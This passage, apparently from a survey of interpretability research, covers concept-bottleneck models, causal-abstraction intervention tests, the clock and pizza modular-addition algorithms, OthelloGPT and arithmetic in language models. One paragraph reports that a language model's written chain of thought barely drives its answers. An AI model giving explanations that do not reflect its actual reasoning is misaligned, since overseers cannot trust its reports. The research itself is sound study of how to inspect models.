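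CCW-Net's good flight results also depend on its vectors containing more than a yes or no for each concept. With one number per concept, its error on the controls rose from 0.123 to 0.412 and its active share fell to 69.9%. The extra content is leakage under the definition above, although Rountree and colleagues say it describes how a concept is expressed, for instance what kind of lead pursuit this is. A pilot who reads "lead pursuit, climb" doesn't learn what the other numbers encode, and the controls can change while those two labels stay the same. So even an active share of 100% would not show that the model depends on concepts in the formal sense.

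The trade-off is reversed in the driving task. The version of CCW-Net in the table, which has one number per concept, had an error of 0.042, against 0.0015 for CW-Net, though both could drive the track. With 16 numbers per concept, CCW-Net's error fell to 0.0025, but its active share fell to 75.3%.

#### Absent concepts

Rountree and colleagues assume that absent concepts should have no effect, but people do reason from absence. A birdwatcher, for example, may rule out a cardinal because the bird has no crest. A model can't get credit for this kind of reasoning under these measurements. If its value for "has crest" is exactly zero, swapping it with another zero changes nothing, no matter how much the output relies on that value. If the value is slightly above zero, the same reliance can produce an effect that counts against the model.

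The extra training terms take the assumption further. One penalises any change in the output when someone switches on an absent concept. For a climbing aircraft, that means the controls should stay the same if "dive" also becomes active, though most pilots would probably expect some response.

#### The bird comparison

In the bird task, the attributes have no mutually exclusive alternatives to swap, so Rountree and colleagues instead set each concept to "absent" in turn and measured how much the output changed. This method suits CCW-Net because, unlike the standard bottleneck, it represents an absent concept as a vector of length zero, which has no content to contribute. Concept labels also had a weight of 1 in CCW-Net's training but only 0.01 in the standard bottleneck's, which may have contributed to the gap.

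The standard bottleneck's 41.6% is less weak than the comparison suggests, because only about seven of the 112 attributes are active in a typical image. Those seven account for about 6% of the effect each, while the other 105 account for just under 0.6% each, so a present attribute has roughly ten times the influence of an absent one. Still, the absent attributes, which a user would expect to be irrelevant, together account for 58.4% of the effect.

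Given the same numbers, the concept accuracy of 97.7% is less impressive, because a model that called every attribute absent would be right about 94% of the time. An error rate of 2.3% over 112 attributes means two or three mistakes per image, which is a lot when only seven attributes are present. The accuracy is probably also inflated, because about 80% of the test images were also used to fine-tune the underlying network.

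#### Agreement with a person's account

None of these figures measures mechanism-level alignment. The shares reflect the size of a change but not its direction, so a controller that pushed the nose down whenever "climb" was active could score as well as one that pulled it up. An engineer can use a high share to decide which concepts to examine, but she would still have to compare their effects with her own account of them.

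### Sensitivity to small changes

Barbiero and colleagues compute their local test of dependence on concepts from two sets of directions: those in which a small change to the input would alter the concepts, and those in which it would alter the output. The score is the part of the output's directions that the concepts don't cover:

violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀ Q_f‖² / rank(∇f).

Q_c and Q_f are sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span the concepts' directions and the output's directions, respectively. The rank is the number of output directions. For one concept direction and one output direction at an angle θ, the formula reduces to sin²θ. If the concept responds only to the first of two input features and the output responds equally to both, the angle is 45 degrees and the violation is 0.5.

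Barbiero and colleagues applied the test to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in concept layer of about 33,000 supervised and 101,000 unsupervised concepts. They kept only the most active supervised concepts and increased their number step by step. The violation fell below 0.1 at about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised set. This is more informative than a low violation for all 33,000 would be, since a model can hardly fail the test with so many concepts.

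The researchers measured the hidden state from which Steerling computes the next word, not the prediction itself, though only a linear map separates the two. A more important limitation is that the unsupervised concepts may respond to the same small changes as the supervised ones. The test shows that 500 supervised concepts can account for nearly all of the local variation, but the model might still compute its prediction partly through unsupervised concepts.

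Barbiero and colleagues trained four concept-based language models, including a small one of the same design. Its average response to changes in its concepts was the weakest of the four. But when they suppressed a whole group of related concepts in this model, the probability of the associated words fell almost to zero.

Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to check. Keeping only the 16 most active made the predictions depend on exactly those 16, but the model became worse at predicting text.

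Barbiero and colleagues ran a similar test on chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. They repeatedly prompted Qwen2.5, a model from 2024, for an answer with an explanation, and treated the explanation as the set of concepts. The violation was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the model's predictions are largely independent of its explanations.

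That conclusion may be too strong. A chain of thought can influence an answer because the model reads its own words as input. Very small changes to the input often leave every written word the same, so a test based on them could miss this influence. Rewriting a step and checking whether the answer changes would test this more directly. The high score is still a good reason not to treat a written explanation as a concept layer.

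Researchers often use vision-language models to produce concept labels for other models instead of labeling images by hand. But in the redness experiment, all three vision-language models ranked shades of red wrongly, and Moondream2 and Qwen2 also contradicted themselves, even though Barbiero and colleagues asked them about each pair three times and took the majority answer. A concept-based model that used such labels would be trained on their errors too. In the flight task, errors in 10% of the labels cut the active concepts' share by about 26 percentage points but barely changed concept accuracy.

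## Intervention tests that look for a human algorithm inside an ordinary network

The parts of an ordinary network aren't labelled with concepts, so a researcher who suspects that the network solves a problem the way a person does must first guess where it represents the variables in the person's algorithm. She can then change the network's internal state there and check whether the output changes as it would in the person's algorithm. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, with the network as the detailed system and the person's algorithm as the simpler causal model.

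### Swapping a stored sum

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that adds three numbers correctly. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the network adds the first two numbers to get S, stores the third as w, and then computes S + w. The researcher suspects that a group of neurons, L, holds S.

She runs the network on a base input, [1, 3, 5], for which the algorithm computes S = 4 and outputs 9. She then runs it on a source input, [4, 5, 6], for which S = 9, and records the state of L. She runs the base input again but overwrites L with the recorded state. In the algorithm, replacing S = 4 with S = 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence that L plays the role of S. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Because the inserted state comes from a real run, she doesn't need to know how the network encodes a 9.

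Other outputs would suggest that L holds something else. An output of 9 would mean that L has no influence here, and 11 would suggest that it holds only the second number (1 + 5 + 5). An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because L could hold the first number (4 + 3 + 5) or the sum of the last two (1 + 11). Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score badly on this measure.

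To state the condition in general, let f(x) be the value of the algorithm's inner variable for input x, and let g(x, v) be its answer when that variable has the value v. The algorithm matches the network if, for every base b and source s,

N(b, L ← L(s)) = g(b, f(s)),

where the left side is the network's output for b after L has taken its state from s.

The function f concerns the variable, because L has to carry whatever f computes from the source. The function g concerns the mechanism, because the rest of the network has to combine that value with the base input as the algorithm does. A single output tests both, so a failure doesn't show whether the variable or the mechanism is wrong.

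A pass also doesn't prove that L stores the sum of the first two numbers. L might hold 4 and 5 separately, and the network might add all three numbers at the end. Every swap would still succeed, since 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, but the sum of the first two numbers would exist only in the researcher's translation. She could check for this by comparing the states of L for inputs that begin with 4 and 5 and inputs that begin with 2 and 7, which have the same sum. At the mechanism level, a pass shows what the later layers compute from L, but not the steps they use.

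### Learning the alignment map

A variable is often spread across several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold h₁ = S + w and h₂ = S − w, and the network outputs h₁. The neurons hold (9, −1) for the base input and (15, 3) for the source. Replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value gives an output of 15, and doing the same for the second gives 9, so neither seems to hold S. But if we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, we get (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which depends only on S, and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which depends only on w. Swapping the first of these and rotating back gives (14, 4), so the output is 14, the sum of the source's S and the base's w.

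Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for such coordinates automatically:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that may hold the variable.
2. An alignment map φ converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. It must be reversible, and in the original method it is a rotation.
3. For a pair of inputs, the program swaps the chosen coordinates, converts the result back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish its computation.
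4. Gradient descent adjusts φ, but not the network, to make the algorithm's answer more probable.
5. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that she held back from training.

Training rewards only the right output after a swap. The method never compares the chosen coordinates with the variable they are supposed to hold.

### How a flexible map can match any algorithm

The map could therefore do the algorithm's work itself. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

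- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer. This is almost surely true of transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
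- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, a hidden state identifies its input, so the map can work like a lookup table. It computes the algorithm's variable from the input and writes the value into one coordinate, while the spare coordinates preserve everything else. After a swap, the inverse map computes the algorithm's answer and selects a hidden state that leads to it, which the third assumption guarantees exists. In the adding network, the inverse map could compute 9 + 5 and supply any state that makes the later layers output 14, even if the network never adds the first two numbers on their own.

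The fifth assumption is necessary because, without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and leave the network's own answer. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to networks that fail at the task, and the evidence about them comes from experiments.

In one task, a small network receives four lists of four numbers. It has to answer yes if the first two lists are equal and so are the last two, or if neither pair is equal. The trained networks were right more than 99% of the time. Sutter and colleagues tested whether the networks matched an algorithm that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the two intermediate results are easiest to find early in the network. With a flexible map, itself a ten-layer network, the match was nearly perfect in every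 layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80%, though this is only a partial match because guessing gets about 50%.

Another algorithm for the same task, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step, scored near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the hidden states seem to contain the first list. A low score can therefore result from a weak search as well as from a wrong algorithm.

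The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other. The model must name the recipient. The algorithm's inner variable records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task, yet the flexible map could align the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect for models with random weights and lower for the two small models after full training.

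The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. A linear map came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

If the map that translates the network's variables into those of the human algorithm can carry out the algorithm itself, a perfect score is no evidence that the network does. A mechanism-level match therefore means little unless the researcher restricts the map to one too simple to contain the algorithm.

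Causal abstraction alone also doesn't guarantee the readable translation that Marconato and colleagues require. If a network stored temperatures in a shuffled order and its later layers used the same encoding, it would pass every swap test, but an engineer couldn't read the variable.

### Restricting the map, the test inputs and the interventions

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is reason to think the network encodes the concept linearly. They find it suggestive that the linear map's score tracked Pythia's progress, but admit they can't justify this intuition formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task. A linear map could also miss concepts that a network encodes nonlinearly.

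*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Suppose a language model has a neuron that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. A separate direction, n, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

An intervention can swap the position along a line at 45 degrees to both directions. If the base sentence has a man, the source has a woman and n is the same in both, the swap moves the gender neuron from −1 to 0 and increases n by 1. If that increase is enough to cross the boundary between singular and plural, the subject's gender appears to control the verb. In this example, a rotation can transfer at most half of the gender difference to n, but a general linear map can amplify the difference.

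Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a "parasite feature" in a Pythia model, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. The swaps made plural verbs more likely when the source sentence had a female subject, although every subject was singular. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the researchers prove that rotations alone can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

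A more worrying case involves an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. Researchers used the same kind of map to find a "carry" variable in the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. Inserting the state from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind had a high success rate. However, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In subject-verb agreement in number, a genuine case, the two directions could line up.

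When the researchers deleted both directions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left accuracy at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. This suggests that the model doesn't need the supposed carry variable, but the evidence is weaker than in the gender example because the carry does determine the tens digit, and networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

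Researchers had already disagreed about effects of this kind. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that the rest of the network ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a swap can use an ignored direction and still be faithful to the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead attributed the problem to linking two directions that have no causal connection when the network runs normally.

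**New inputs.** A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen. In another experiment with the sentences about giving, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, and the flexible map scored poorly on the new names. An ordinary held-out set would have missed the problem, because the maps did well on new sentences that reused the training names. Testing on new content won't necessarily expose a parasite feature, though, because such a feature needs only two directions, which may work equally well for new inputs.

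The theorem about flexible maps covers only swaps that insert states from possible runs. Requiring a match for other settings too makes the test harder to pass, but it can force the network into states it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

Another option is to count an intervention only if it sets all the coordinates for one concept to fixed values. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study this rule in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no variables, x₁ and x₂, in separate slots, and these are recoded as y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂ = x₂. The recoding loses no information, and every intervention has a translation, but "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy y₂ into y₁". This breaks the rule because y₁ is no longer set to a fixed value.

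Zaghw and colleagues prove that a recoding keeps every match of this kind intact exactly when it recodes each concept's block of coordinates separately and reversibly, then at most rearranges the coordinates. The researcher must also update the translation to fit the recoding. Such recodings keep the concepts separate, but they still include the shuffled temperature scale.

### Several algorithms in one network

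More than one algorithm can pass the test on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A person could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. A person could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either. The two methods have different intermediate variables.

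Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network, and both achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Each algorithm also matched several different sets of neurons. They then reversed the order, first finding parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour and then interpreting them. Many parts reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations.

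Two yes-or-no inputs allow only four cases, so the test has few chances to expose a wrong algorithm. A larger task would provide more cases, but a larger network also offers more places to find an accidental match. Méloux and colleagues consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. Several explanations might be enough to predict or control a network, but determining whether it reasons as a person does would require stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree.

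*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) shows that the mechanisms it recovers are unique only up to a recoding of the hidden variables' values, and gives conditions under which that recoding must be linear or order-preserving. A concept's name can still apply after either kind of recoding. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats explanations as non-unique and varies seven choices that an analyst has to make. It finds that evidence about a network's circuits does not hold up when these choices change.

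In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without trying to identify it. They create variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, then measure how well a linear transformation converts one network's internal representations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second by this measure.

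They tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They hand-coded six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting networks scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but 0.01 when compared with the counting networks. A researcher could perhaps use the method to look for a human algorithm by hand-coding a network that follows it and comparing that network with an ordinary one. Sun and Toneva argue that asking whether two algorithms are the same makes sense only at a chosen level of description, so the researcher would first have to decide how much detail counts.

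### The clock and the pizza

The level of description is also central to a dispute about modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Researchers often train networks on a version with 59 hours, and many of these networks learn to represent each number as a point on a circle. Nanda and colleagues (2023) reported that a transformer solved the task by adding the angles of the two points. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and describes another procedure that starts from the same circle.

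On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees. In general, for numbers a and b and an angle w between neighbouring numbers, the midpoint is

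cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of the midpoint between two numbers on the circle depends on their sum, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. When the numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and cannot identify their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The pizza network reduces such errors by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

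The two algorithms also score each possible answer c differently. The clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza's score is the same expression multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so a network using it is less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention, which lets a model weigh its inputs differently, and one with attention fixed at a constant value.

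| Measurement | Ordinary attention ("clock") | Constant attention ("pizza") |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in a and in b | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance (low if confidence depends on a − b) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

When the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

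On this reading, the two networks have different mechanisms but the same variables, which anyone who can read a clock would recognise. Only the clock network matches the account of a person who adds hours by turning the hand. Correct answers can't distinguish the networks, and neither can an interchange intervention that replaces everything the later layers receive, because each network would then output the sum of the source pair. Zhong and colleagues also left part of the pizza mechanism unexplained. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they confirmed the angle-doubling step by running every possible input, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

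In later work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method rather than two algorithms. The method is related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its own circle, and the groups jointly pick out the sum. At this level, the clock and the pizza differ only in how they carry out the steps.

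Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the low-level steps are nearly the same too. If attention added the angles, the values entering the next layer should form a circle on which position depends only on a + b. In a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, they instead found the filled disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm would produce. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, they also recorded which input pair activated each neuron most strongly. The results for the two kinds of attention were only about 0.02 apart, while their distances from the results for a simpler network that adds the two points directly were 0.10 and 0.12.

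This is strong evidence against angle addition in the attention layer, since it includes one of the original clock networks. The networks' outputs still differ, though. Zhong and colleagues found that confidence depended much more on the distance between a and b in one network than in the other. Someone whose account is only "combine the two positions on the circle and read off the sum" could accept both networks, but would have reason to reject the pizza network if they also required 1 + 7 to be as clear a case as 4 + 4.

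## Case studies of language and sequence models that represent the right quantities

The modular addition networks represented numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock, but researchers disagreed about how the networks used this representation. Similar questions have come up for models that predict board game moves, do ordinary arithmetic and forecast the orbits of planets.

### A game board inside a sequence model

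In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves such as C3 or D5, without showing it the board or the rules. The games consisted of random legal moves, and OthelloGPT learned to predict which moves could come next. Its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

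In OthelloGPT, the human concept is what each square of the board contains. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* how researchers found it with linear probes. Probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer on.

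The variable-level match therefore depends on the person. A player who thinks of "my discs" and "your discs" needs no translation to understand the network's variables. A player who thinks in black and white needs two concepts, the disc's colour and whose turn it is, to account for one of the network's variables, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. This violates D1, although she can easily translate in her head.

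The network also uses these variables to predict moves. When researchers edit its activations so that the probe decodes a different board, the network predicts moves that are legal on the new board. Other architectures also represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

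Being able to read the board from a network doesn't reveal which rules the network applies to it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) demonstrated this in *MetaOthello* by training single transformers on two games at once. Their variants of Othello include one that flips only the outermost two enclosed discs and another that removes enclosed discs and has a different test for legal moves. The transformers represented the board in much the same way for both games. Using a probe fitted to ordinary Othello to alter the represented board in the other game worked almost as well as using that game's own probe. The researchers also found activity in the middle layers that tracks which game is in progress, and changing it could switch the rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

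### How the network updates the board

A person can work out the position by setting up the first four discs and replaying the game, placing each disc and flipping the ones it encloses. After 50 moves, she has made 50 updates to the board, each starting from the previous result. OthelloGPT has only eight layers, so it can't perform 50 updates in a row before each prediction.

OthelloGPT also can't reuse the finished board from one move earlier. In a transformer, a layer can use information from earlier positions in the sequence only if lower layers produced it. A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), explains that if the network completes the board in layer 5, the board after move 19 becomes available to the computation for move 20 only in layer 6, too late for layer 5 to use it.

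Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably computes the board state from many local rules. For example, one neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule applies only to these squares, not to similar lines elsewhere. It also doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers correct. In the early layers, the probe's reading of a square often switches back and forth.

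Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found something a little closer to replaying the game. The attention layers copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. This description predicted, with 81.8% accuracy, the colours the attention layers produced for occupied squares. Like a person, the network starts from earlier versions of the board, but it averages over roughly the last ten unfinished versions instead of updating one finished board.

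Maar also tested whether single neurons flip discs. He assigned neurons to rules such as "flip the one disc that lies between the new disc and C2, going up and to the left", then switched off all the neurons in a layer except those whose rules applied to the current move. The remaining neurons flipped discs no more accurately than a layer with every neuron switched off, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that each neuron follows one interpretable rule. The evidence is mild because he tested only one family of rules and checked his code thoroughly on only one example.

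### From the board to the legal moves

The network matches the human account much more closely in the next step, where it works out which moves are legal. An Othello player checks whether a square is empty and whether a line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of her own. Applying this rule to every square, direction and line length gives 1,036 patterns, the same number that Lin and colleagues report. They found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. With a cutoff of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on the neurons, the share rose to 90.6%.

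These percentages may be too low. Of the 1,036 patterns, 76 (counted from the board layout) can never occur because they require one of the four centre squares to be empty. If the published percentages include these 76, the neurons cover about 81% of the possible patterns at the strict cutoff and 98% at the looser one.

Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. When they replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

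The trees can check at most four conditions in sequence, but recognizing a line of three enclosed discs takes five: one empty square, three of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. Some of the unexplained neurons may therefore follow the human rule for longer lines.

A finer test targeted one pattern at a time. If certain neurons detect that a move is legal along a diagonal, switching them off should make the move less probable when the diagonal makes it legal, but not when a row does. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board.

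| Effect on the move's probability | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through another pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways of recognising the same pattern. The targeted neurons had less effect on the 12 squares next to the centre.

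### Arithmetic in language models

Students learn to subtract 68 from 226 column by column, working from right to left and borrowing where necessary. The language model Llama 3 doesn't receive separate digits, because it reads every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how two versions of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, handle such problems.

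The study first swapped activations between problems, one component at a time, to find the parts that affect the answer. These parts accounted for 96% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's performance, measured on problems it answers correctly. From the middle layers on, a probe could read the answer, and about 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. If another neuron promoted results that end in 8, the two together would promote 158, 168 and 178, and a third that promoted results below 165 would single out 158. No single neuron performs the subtraction, and Nikankin and colleagues call the combination a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the most important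 neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those that the heuristic predicts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method in three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve shaped like a spiral staircase. The position around the curve repeats at regular intervals, as the last digit of a number does, while the height reflects the number's overall size. To add two numbers, the models combine the numbers' helices with a version of the clock algorithm, which produces the helix for the sum. Interventions on the helix strongly affected addition and subtraction, and the helix also played a part in multiplication and integer division.

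The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the inputs to individual neurons with helices, and a neuron that responds to one stretch of a helix would look like a detector for a range of numbers or for a repeating digit. Some of the heuristics may therefore be parts of the trigonometric method observed in individual neurons. However, Nikankin and colleagues regard the trigonometric features that earlier researchers found as only part of a more complex mechanism.

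These models represent the numbers and reach the right sum without adding column by column. The carry variable in Llama 3.1 was the strongest candidate for a step from the schoolbook method, but removing it barely lowered the model's accuracy.

### Whether many heuristics are a different mechanism

A collection of small rules can be an algorithm even if it doesn't look like one. Another comment on the post by Lin and colleagues compares OthelloGPT with a circuit that adds numbers in parallel. Each gate performs a trivial operation on a few bits, and no single gate adds the numbers. A program that checks legal moves in a loop would look just as fragmented if all its checks ran at once. Drawing on the theory of circuits, the commenter proposes testing whether a short description can generate all the rules. If one can, the rules may be an ordinary algorithm that runs in parallel.

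OthelloGPT's neurons for legal moves largely pass this test, because all the patterns follow from one sentence about empty squares and enclosed lines. Someone whose rule says only which moves are legal, and not the order of the checks, could accept these neurons as a more detailed description of that rule. The network would need new neurons for a larger board, but this shouldn't count against it, since an adding circuit also needs more gates for longer numbers.

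The network's rule for updating A4, however, ignores who owns the discs, so it is not an instance of the flipping rule and can give a result the flipping rule never would. The network also has no step that computes the board after move 20 from the finished board after move 19. A person whose account of updating includes that step has to reject the network's mechanism, even if the final board is almost always right.

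The difference could matter in rare positions, where corrections from other rules may fail. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how much probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58, whereas applying the rules correctly would keep it at zero throughout. They also tested whether the network's activations could reveal illegal moves in a game. A measure based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. They leave open whether these shifts play any causal role.

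Training data also matter. Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. The model could give different predictions for the same board depending on the opening that led to it, and when researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. Both sets of games followed the rules of Othello, but the championship games included far fewer of the positions those rules allow.

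Whether the models have a single method of adding depends on whether the helix generates the heuristics. If a few formulas with different intervals predict which neurons exist and what they respond to, the models do have one method, though not the one taught in school. If the neurons' patterns have no such common source, "bag of heuristics" accurately describes the mechanism itself.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

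Newton explained orbits by a force. The sun attracts a planet with strength

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force changes the planet's velocity, which changes its position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions of later positions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

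To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's mechanics, researchers trained it a little further on examples of forces. A model that already works with masses, positions and velocities should extend a few examples correctly. After training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which omits distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

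This comparison could seem unfair, because a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force readings from every test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Newton's law did not emerge in either case.

The five formulas probably don't correspond to five laws inside the network. A search that has to fit poor predictions with sines, cosines and exponentials will find an odd formula, and another sample can easily produce a different one. The network's failure to predict forces is a firmer result, but it shows what the network learns from new examples, and only indirectly how it computes the next position.

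Vafa and colleagues also tested three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models the positions in five solar systems and ten force values for each system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test was small and models have improved greatly since.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the problem to the variables. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on its representations of these symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that the network can't compute distances or forces without an accurate map. However, its predictions were extremely accurate, so it probably encodes precise positions in a form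 that this probe couldn't recover.

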